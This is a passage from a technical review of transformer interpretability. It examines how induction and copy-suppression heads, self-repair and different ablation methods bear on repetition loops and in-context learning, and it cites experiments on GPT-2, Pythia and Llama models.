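Suppose p is 0.3 and n is 5. The teacher takes the right step with a probability of 0.7. For the student, each new step has a probability of 0.14 and repeating has a probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding makes it repeat. If it then faces the same choice with the same uncertainty, it will repeat again, even without a copying head.

Pipis and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to find a path through a star-shaped graph, with several branches leading out from a centre. Finding the right branch is hard, but going back to the start is easy. In the training data, the path moved towards the goal 70 per cent of the time and went back the other 30 per cent. On the harder graph, the models kept going back at low temperatures, and greedy decoding scored below chance.

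They also describe a loop in which the model keeps moving but repeats its mistakes. When several next steps are equally good, small errors in learning make the model slightly prefer one of them. The same preference tends to recur in similar situations, and greedy decoding then picks that step every time. Copying by similarity could be one source of this repetition, because the earlier choice is still in the context, but a stable error in the model's weights would have the same effect.

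Real responses show similar patterns. On one AIME problem about pairing letters into words, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept deriving the same fact about how each word is formed, and eventually repeated one sentence endlessly. When the researchers gave the text up to that final loop to QwQ-32B, the student's teacher, it continued without getting stuck, so the repetitive text alone didn't force the loop. In another response, about numbers divisible by 22, the student made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times.

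Models loop more often on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping rate was 51 per cent on the hardest problems and 13 per cent on the easiest. This fits the idea that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain how to make progress. Once a loop is under way, however, the model is extremely confident about its next token.

Duan and colleagues found that a statement loop often begins before any sentence repeats exactly. They grouped a model's sentences by their internal representations and saw the model cycling between the same groups while still using different words. Copying by similarity might explain this early stage, but literal copying can't. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually common just before the exact repetition starts, as the model repeatedly abandons one attempt and begins another. Numerical loops, by contrast, mostly start after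 long calculations have filled the context with digits.

After the loop has started, most attention goes to the very beginning of the text and to recent tokens. Duan and colleagues argue that this keeps the model in the loop, because the recent tokens are repetitive. Induction heads may well account for some of that attention, since the previous copy of a short repeated sentence is among the recent tokens. But an attention pattern is only correlational evidence. Removing induction heads after a loop has formed would test more directly whether they sustain it than removing them from the start, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

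So copying heads are the most plausible cause of a loop when the prompt already contains repetition. In reasoning models, a loop is more likely to start because the model can't find a step or keeps making the same error. Copying can then make the repetition more exact and harder to stop.

A higher temperature gives the model more chances to leave a loop, but it doesn't teach the model the missing step. Student models at high temperatures still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, and Duan and colleagues found numerical loops even at a temperature of 1. Damping the copying heads wouldn't teach the model the missing step either.

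Duan and colleagues instead try to predict statement loops. Their method monitors the model's internal activations for the shift that accompanies repeated self-correction. It adds up small departures from normal and gives a warning when the total passes a threshold, so it responds to a long series of failed attempts but not to a brief hesitation. A program could then stop the response early or try a different approach.

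## Heads that suppress copying, and what they do to ablation results

Some attention heads lower the logit of a word that other parts of the network are about to copy. The heads that counteracted repetition in Pythia's loops may work this way. Copy-suppressing heads limit copying in the intact model and make it harder to interpret the effect of removing a copying head.

The clearest account of this mechanism is *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which describes a single head, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small.

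### One head and one sentence

Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head acts at the word "and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the sentence.
2. The head's query reflects this prediction and matches the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

In a hypothetical example, "love" has a logit of 12.0 and "war" has 11.5, and no other word is likely, so their probabilities are about 62 and 38 per cent. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5, the probability of "war" rises to about 73 per cent, even though the head leaves the logit of "war" unchanged.

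An induction head searches for earlier copies of the current token, whereas L10H7 searches for the token the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues checked this in the head's weights by building a query from each token in the vocabulary, as though the model were predicting it. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the best match was the same token. In 84.7 per cent of cases, a token that the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most.

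### What the 76.9 per cent measures

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers reduced the head to copy suppression alone. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each token's own logit. Averages replaced the rest. They then compared this with replacing the head's whole direct output by its average:

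effect explained = 1 − (change with the reduced head / change with the averaged head)

"Change" means KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities move from their original values. For example, if averaging the head's output changed the predictions by 0.100 and reducing the head changed them by 0.023, the effect explained would be 77 per cent. The measured figure was 76.9 per cent on text similar to GPT-2's training data, and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where the head mattered most.

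The 76.9 per cent figure describes one head's direct influence on the output, not the share of copying errors that the head prevents. The researchers don't explain what determines how strongly the head acts in a given context.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether L10H7 protects facts from false statements in the prompt, using prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 gave the true answer in 412 of 10,000 cases. A tenfold increase in the attention to the false word from L10H7 and another suppressing head, L11H10, raised this to 5,274.

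But when the first sentence was true, the same change made the model repeat the true answer less often, lowering the rate to under 70 per cent. The heads suppress a repeated word whether it is true or false. Many of the gains on false statements also seem to come from copying the answer from the subject's name. With the boosted heads, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71 per cent of the time when the subject's name contained it, but only 23 per cent when it didn't.

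### Suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in Pythia models. Campregher and colleagues saw the same general suppression in Pythia-6.9B, where some heads favoured the true answer for one category of question and the false answer for another.

The most detailed later evidence comes from smaller models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters through training. The test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Early in training, the models usually gave a higher probability to "John", the repeated name. At its worst, the smallest model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 32 per cent of cases.

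At that stage, some heads were already copying the repeated name. The head that later suppressed that name most gave its second mention less than 1 per cent of its attention, but this rose to 85 per cent within 1,000 training steps. When the researchers put the fully trained head's parameters into the early model, the right name's margin moved 35 per cent of the way to its final value, compared with 68 and 41 per cent in the two larger models. This order fits one suggestion by McDougall and colleagues, that suppressing heads form to restrain copying that develops earlier, but it doesn't establish why they form.

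Suppression may serve other purposes too. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a suppressing head in small networks trained to sort lists. This head works alongside the copying head and can't receive its output. Suppression slightly increased the model's confidence in that case, whereas L10H7 reduces GPT-2's overconfidence.

Little research from 2025 or 2026 examines copy suppression in larger models. The closest study is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which identifies five heads in Gemma 3-12B that help lower an answer's probability when the question contains a negation. Replacing their outputs with those from the question without the negation shifted the normalised gap between the original answer and its alternative by 21.4 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for random heads from the same layers. These heads may suppress the original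 answer or may only promote it less when the question is negated.

### Removing a copier with a suppressor behind it

If a suppressing head responds to a copying head, removing the copying head also reduces the suppression. This invented example shows how each part of a network contributes to the logit of a copied word.

| Source | Copier present | Copier removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 3.0 | 0.0 |
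| Suppressor | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Final logit | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The copier contributes 3 logits directly, but removing it lowers the final logit by only 1.5. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as:

self-repair = change in the final logit − change in the head's direct contribution

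Here that gives −1.5 − (−3.0) = 1.5. The change occurs because the suppressor has less to suppress, so explaining it doesn't require the purpose that the name suggests.

McDougall and colleagues measured this on sentences like the one about Mary and John. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and L10H7 and L11H10 partly suppress it. When the researchers removed the name movers, these two heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads. That estimate is for one narrow task in one small model. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original contribution.

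Ablation therefore tends to understate how strongly a copying head promotes a word. The five-head ablation in GPT-J, for example, may understate how strongly those heads promoted the false labels. The smaller change in output still correctly measures how much the intact model's output depends on having that head.

If an ablation removes a head that suppresses copying along with the heads that copy, copying may fall less than expected or even increase. This is one possible reason GPT-2 became more repetitive without its top induction heads.

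### Backup heads and effects that don't add up

Much of the other compensation for the missing name movers comes from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way to suppressors. Backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, but attend to it more and copy it themselves once the name movers are gone.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this can hide a head's importance. Removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

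Backups are hard to find in an intact model because they may be doing almost nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head both before and after they remove the main group, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. With this method, a known backup outranked another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

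It isn't clear how much self-repair affects induction heads. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that induction heads don't seem to be subject to it. But in the small networks Singh and colleagues studied, the remaining induction heads almost fully made up for the loss of the strongest one.

Adding up separate effects can also overstate the joint effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports this for groups of heads that include the strongest induction heads. The effect of removing those heads plus the effect of removing the rest of their group was well over the effect of removing the whole group. A chain of heads would produce this result. If copying needs both a previous-token head and an induction head, removing either one stops it, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

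When one of the heads is a suppressor, adding the effects of separate ablations can predict even the direction of the combined effect wrongly. In the example above, removing only the copier lowers the logit by 1.5, and removing only the suppressor raises it by 1.8. These changes add up to a rise of 0.3, but removing both heads lowers the logit by 1.2.

### Zero and mean ablation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Zero ablation can therefore overstate the importance of the information a head takes from the prompt, much as it did for the early MLP's processing of individual tokens in Fittschen and colleagues' model.

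The choice between zeroing heads and replacing their outputs with averages doesn't always matter much. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the five heads most important for grade-school maths lowered performance by 40.6 per cent, and using averages lowered it by 36.3 per cent. The difference is within the variation between test samples. Removing five random heads lowered performance by 6.0 per cent.

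Zero ablation can also err in the other direction because of the rescaling step before a model's final matrix. The step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda give the result for a head whose output affects only the final stream:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct contribution

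Here r is the stream's size before the ablation divided by its size afterwards. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the head appears less than half as important as it is. Rushing and Nanda tried to measure this effect, and by their rough estimate rescaling restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. In their tests, zeroing changed the stream's size most.

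Rescaling distorts the margin between two words much less, because it magnifies both logits. With the same r, it would add only 0.06 to a margin of 3.

Mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. If they all contain the same distractor, the average may still promote it, and the ablation will understate the head's role. Using the head's output from one other prompt can instead overstate the benefit of removing the copied name. Dahiya and Blondin point out that such a prompt has its own names, so the replacement may help by promoting a competing name. They therefore averaged over prompts with many different names and tested the result on other names and sentence templates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, optimal ablation, which replaces an output with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss.

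### Matched random heads

An ablation study without a control can easily overstate the role of the chosen heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) chose the five heads in GPT-2 Small whose removal most hurt the copying of repeated words, then tested them on new prompts. Removing one of these heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

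Matching by layer matters because heads in some layers have larger effects whatever their role. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this for reasoning models by removing as many random heads from each layer as the main test removes. The method stops working when the chosen set is very large. One set in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* included 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads, and its layer-matched control had to reuse 222 of those same heads. Removing the control heads eliminated 90.5 per cent of the behaviour under study, so comparing the chosen set with this control would greatly understate the chosen heads' role.

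Even when removing the chosen heads does more damage than removing random ones, that also doesn't show that the chosen heads copy. Removing Huang's five heads hurt arithmetic too. The extra damage to copying was 0.139 nats, which wasn't clearly more than chance, and it shrank to 0.056 in a larger repeat. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing those sets didn't reveal the known backups, so the backups' response depended on which heads were missing.

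Huang also tested a common programming error. A layer joins its heads' outputs and then mixes them through a matrix. The error is to zero one head's share after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output. The results had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Unlike the other problems, this one doesn't bias the results in a predictable direction.

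Accuracy may not show a head's effect. GPT-2 got 99.5 per cent of Huang's copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic prompts, so a head could make the correct answer less likely without changing either score much.

### Heads chosen for the margin they improve

If heads are chosen because removing them raises a margin, reporting that margin overstates the result, partly because some heads look good by luck. Suppose none of a model's 1,000 heads has any effect, but measurement noise makes their apparent effects typically vary by 0.1 logits around zero. Removing any one of the five best-looking heads would appear to raise the margin by nearly 0.3 logits, but on new prompts the average gain would be zero. Luck mattered little for Huang, whose ranking of heads was almost the same on new prompts, with a correlation of 0.974.

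The rest of the excess comes from choosing heads that support rival answers in general, and using new prompts doesn't correct it. The searches for entrainment heads probably chose such heads.

Dahiya and Blondin used two checks against this. They required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name as well as on the repeated one, so that lowering the repeated name alone wouldn't count. They also replaced what the chosen heads read at the first mention of the repeated name with information from a prompt that had the other name there. In all four models tested, the heads' output moved away from the original name and towards the substitute, which is much more direct evidence of copying than a larger margin.

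## What removing copying heads does to in-context learning

If a few heads copy false labels and distractors, removing them might reduce these errors, but the same heads may also help the model learn from correct examples. Early evidence suggested that they do. Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from models of at most three layers eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. But their measure is a poor test of learning a task from examples, and they removed no heads in their few-shot problem about months and animals.

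### Removing the strongest induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot accuracy directly in two larger open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head for prefix matching on random tokens, then used mean ablation to remove the top 1 per cent and the top 3 per cent, or about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

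Their first tasks used arbitrary labels, so the models could not rely on what the label words usually mean. In one task, "Foo" marks letter sequences with a repeating pair, such as X H X H, and "Bar" marks random sequences. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Without examples, both models scored close to chance. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent with 10 examples, or 20 in the four-label task.

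| Task | All heads on | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pairs (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeated last letter (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Mirrored letters (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

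Removing 31 heads left the model near chance on the letter tasks, while removing random heads did much less damage. InternLM2-20B lost less accuracy on the letter tasks. Its accuracy on repeating pairs fell from 88.1 to 72.5 per cent when the top 3 per cent of heads were removed. It lost 36 points on the four-label word pairs, about as much as Llama-3-8B.

The two-label word task also shows that these heads do more than match identical tokens. If the query was "mango shark", the examples never included a pair such as "mango monkey". To use the examples, the model had to recognise that a different fruit and a different animal belong to the same categories as "mango" and "shark".

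Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but blocked part of their attention. Tokens could no longer attend to those that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. A colon, for example, could not attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. Blocking this pattern in the top 1 per cent of heads did about as much damage as removing them. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did slightly more damage than removal for the top 1 per cent of heads, and much more for the top 3 per cent. The heads evidently depend on this attention pattern. But any head that uses the labels must attend to them, so the result doesn't show that these heads copy them.

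### Ordinary labels and arbitrary ones

On ordinary text classification, how far accuracy fell depended on how much the model needed the examples. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy with and without the top 1 per cent of its induction heads. In the last two columns, "Foo" and "Bar" replace the ordinary labels ("Yes" and "No", or "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews).

| Dataset | No examples | Ten examples | Ten examples, heads removed | Ten, Foo/Bar | Ten, Foo/Bar, heads removed |
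|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.4 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 70.7 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 70.0 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 70.3 | 51.4 |
| Opinion or fact (SUBJ) | 52.6 | 74.7 | 60.7 | 69.8 | 49.7 |

The model can judge a film review without examples, and when the labels were real words, removing the copying heads lowered its score by only 2.1 points. With "Foo" and "Bar", it had to learn what each label meant from the examples, and the same removal lowered its score by 23.3 points. Removing random heads lowered it by 1 point. On SUBJ, the model scored near chance without examples even though the labels were "Yes" and "No", and removing the copying heads eliminated most of the improvement from the examples.

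Crosbie and Shutova summarise these results as the percentage of the examples' benefit that the model loses. The raw accuracies are more informative, since this percentage can make small changes look dramatic. For film reviews it is 113 per cent, because ten examples had added only 2.2 points.

The pattern varies. With ordinary labels, performance on Ethos hardly fell, although the examples had improved it by 10 points. In InternLM2-20B, accuracy on film reviews with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels fell by less than a point, while accuracy on a test of inference between sentences fell from 80.1 to 61.7 per cent. Still, induction heads seem to matter a great deal in many tasks where the model has to learn from the prompt how inputs map to labels.

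### Heads that carry the task

Induction heads might not deserve all the credit for these results. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function vector heads, which represent the task itself. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they used a method from earlier research by Todd and colleagues:

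1. Give the model many prompts for one task, such as finding antonyms, and average a head's output over them.
2. Make new prompts in which the example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and see whether the right answer becomes more likely.

function vector score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

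For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06. The final score is an average over many tasks. The inserted output is also an average over many prompts, so it carries little information about any one example. A head that only copied a particular antonym would therefore score low, while a head that carried the instruction "give the opposite" could score well.

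In most of the models, summing the average outputs of the top 2 per cent of heads and inserting the result into shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy. This doesn't show that the models normally need those heads, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed them.

Separating induction heads from function vector heads takes some care because the two scores are correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. But the top 2 per cent by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function vector score had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and shared 5 to 15 per cent in the others.

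This overlap can make induction heads look more important than they are. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and a researcher removes the top 100 by induction score. If those include ten of the 20 strongest function vector heads, any drop in accuracy may come from losing those ten. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top 2 per cent of each type of head when removing the other.

They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads for this experiment, with ten examples per task. Without the exclusion, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. With the exclusion, it did about as much damage as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

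When the researchers remove induction heads, they leave in place any head that both copies and carries the task, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that head's copying helps. The experiment shows that heads that only copy contribute little to these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about copying by heads that do both.

Yin and Steinhardt's tasks also differ from Crosbie and Shutova's. Many of them require an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as the capital of a new country. When a task's labels are "Foo" and "Bar", the answer is always in the prompt, and copying it from a similar example is a sensible strategy. Crosbie and Shutova didn't check their heads for function vectors, so some of the performance losses they found may come from removing heads of the mixed kind. But the two results are compatible if a model needs to copy labels for tasks like "Foo" and "Bar" and to represent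 a relation for tasks like naming capitals.

### Accuracy and loss on later tokens

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict with earlier work to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, the ranking of the two kinds of head reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

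This measure favours induction heads partly because plain repetition improves the score. It is also a difference between two losses, so damage that affects early and late tokens equally doesn't change it. The table shows this with invented losses.

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Advantage of token 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Heads A removed | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
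| Heads B removed | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Removing heads A makes every prediction worse but leaves the measure unchanged. Removing heads B does less harm overall and halves it.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) found this pattern in a real model. The study compared an ordinary 36-layer model with a grown model and a looped one. The grown model started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated four middle layers during training until it had 36. The looped model runs one block of eight layers twice for each token it predicts. The ordinary model has about 3 billion parameters, and all three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

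In the ordinary model, removing induction heads reduced the late-token advantage more than removing function vector heads. But when Kapl and colleagues removed 9 per cent of heads and measured the losses directly, function vector heads mattered more, even late in the text. In the grown and looped models, induction heads became more important than function vector heads later in the text.

The grown and looped models also relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than the ordinary model did. They lost more performance on these tasks when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, again keeping the strongest function vector heads. In all three models, removing function vector heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. So the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends on how developers build a model, as well as on its size.

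Duplication partly explains the greater reliance on induction heads. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer network. The looped model has no such copies, but it applies the same heads twice. Its average induction score ended close to the ordinary model's, so stronger prefix matching can't be the whole reason it relies more on these heads. The researchers trained only one model of each type, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

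### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text token by token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The idea comes from research on reading, where people can either sound out a word or recognise it as a unit. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot", evidently able to access the word's meaning but not its letters.

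To find concept heads, the researchers used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output at the point where the model was about to copy "w" and inserted it into a run where "waxwing" had not appeared earlier. If "ax" then became more likely one step later, the head had probably carried the whole word, not just its first token. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

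Most of the strongest token heads were not among the strongest concept heads. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", token heads attended to the word's first token, while concept heads attended to its last token, where models tend to store a word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt listed ten words and began a second list, which the model had to complete with copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms. This is what happened in Llama-2-7B:

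| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation | Falls | Little change |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Falls | Little change |

The model could still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by either route. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was weaker for single-token words, so token heads may help with meaning in those cases.

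Removing token heads sometimes made a model paraphrase text instead of copying it exactly. The researchers removed 32 of these heads from Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence from a novel by Nabokov. The model kept the meaning and most of the vocabulary but dropped a phrase, reordered others and changed some small words. Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, wrote a one-line equivalent. These examples were selected, but they show that a model can lose exact copying and keep much of the text's meaning. Removing more heads eventually stopped the copying altogether.

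Concept heads seem to carry meanings that aren't tied to any one language. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers recorded the outputs of 80 such heads while the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When the researchers inserted the outputs of function vector heads instead, the model translated the original word, but into the other prompt's target language.

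Translation thus uses both concept heads, which supply the word, and function vector heads, which supply the task. But in both Llama models, the strongest concept head is also the strongest function vector head, so removing concept heads may also remove some information about the task.

Removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores might not stop a model from repeating false statements, because it would mostly target token copying. If concept heads remained, the model could still pick up a false claim and paraphrase it.

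### Training a model not to copy

All these experiments remove heads from fully trained models. Induction heads might matter more during training, as a step towards other abilities. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, but no induction head had an early high function vector score that then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider that function vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall as they perform more functions.

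Sahin and colleagues tested the role of copying in training with a method called Hapax, which they first published in November 2025 and named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the training program ignores its prediction of any token that completes a pair that has already occurred. In "the red door opened and the red door closed", the program ignores the second "red" and the second "door", because "the red" and "red door" have appeared before. It counts the second "the", because "and the" is new.

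This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the training loss. A stricter version also ignored pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space, and removed 52.5 per cent. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models with each version and compared them with an ordinary model trained on the same text.

Hapax lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 66 per cent relative to the ordinary model, and the stricter version lowered it by 89 per cent. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model copied 93.7 per cent of random sequences correctly, while the Hapax model copied 13.3 per cent. A control model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random, copied 93.5 per cent, so the drop wasn't simply because the models had fewer predictions to learn from.

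What survived depended on the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent with five examples.

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three listed words | 94.9 | 19.1 | 30.7 |
| Find a person's name in a sentence | 72.0 | 19.9 | 25.8 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 29.1 |
| Present tense to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 38.9 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
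| Sentiment of a text | 64.6 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Topic of a news article | 32.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The Hapax model became much worse at most tasks where it had to take a word from the question. It did as well or better on many tasks that needed a word not in the question, such as naming a capital or changing a tense. Across 34 tasks that the researchers class as needing a new answer, it averaged 19.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model and 10.9 for the stricter version.

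That class includes sentiment and news topics, where the label usually appears among the examples and where the Hapax model did worst. Sahin and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with examples that never contained the right answer. The Hapax model then averaged 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. Sentiment has only two labels, so all five examples now had the wrong one, much as in Liu's test with eight "cat" labels. The ordinary model seems to have copied it, and its score fell to 2.7 per cent. The Hapax model scored 36.8.

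Both comparisons are somewhat lopsided. The standard tests reward a model for copying a label, while the modified ones reward it for avoiding every answer it has seen. Hapax probably teaches a model to avoid repetition, because training counts only tokens that form new pairs. The model therefore learns from a version of English in which a pair never repeats, and its best strategy is to assign low probability to repeats. Consistent with this, six of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. So the experiment gives the model a reason to suppress copying as well as removing the reward for it.

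Whichever comparison is fairer, function vector heads can develop without the usual burst of strong induction heads. In the Hapax model, induction scores never rose suddenly, and only one of 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Function vector heads still formed, and removing them still hurt few-shot tasks. Forming these heads may still require some weaker form of copying, since about a third of the copying ability remained.

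Sahin and colleagues also show that the jump in Olsson's measure mostly reflected the arrival of copying. The late-token advantage rose suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse in the Hapax model. When they counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models did about equally well.

Using the method as a remedy would make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the Hapax model's loss on new text was 3.76, against 2.67 for the ordinary model, because real text contains so much repetition. Both models had low accuracy on many tasks, as expected for models this small, and the main results come from one training run per model. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

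### Training a model to copy more

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. The comparison models trained only on natural text for the same number of steps, so both groups used the same amount of computing.

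In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. The exercises didn't improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the averages differed by a few tenths of a point, and on 19 simpler tasks, the largest model did better when it was trained only on natural text. The exercises also made models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

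Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises reliably increased induction activity, but their results are less clear at the largest model size. At that size, the model trained on natural text had higher peak induction scores and 12 heads that met their criterion, compared with 6 in the model trained on copying. The study is therefore good evidence that more copying practice doesn't automatically help, but weaker evidence about what stronger induction heads would do in a model that large.

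The strongest induction heads were also removed from each layer. This table gives the relative change (%) in average accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads | Natural text, random heads | Copying exercises, induction heads | Copying exercises, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 500 million | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
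| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

Removing copying heads hurt the models trained on natural text more than those trained with the exercises. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced several heads that could stand in for each other, while natural text produced a few that the model depended on. A head's induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much the model needs it. However, the smallest model's results are noisy, since removing random heads produced a gain of 17 per cent.

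They set out to remove 2 per cent of heads, but each layer in these models has only 12 to 24, so removing even one head per layer removes 4 to 8 per cent of the total. They also didn't keep function vector heads in place, so the losses may include the effect of removing some of those. Yin and Steinhardt, too, found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy when they didn't take that precaution.

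### Why some removals cost so little

Removing copying heads sometimes barely hurts performance, as with the false induction heads in GPT-J and the entrainment heads for capital cities. In Llama-3-8B, however, removing a similar share of heads could eliminate most of what the model had learned from its examples. The table compares these results.

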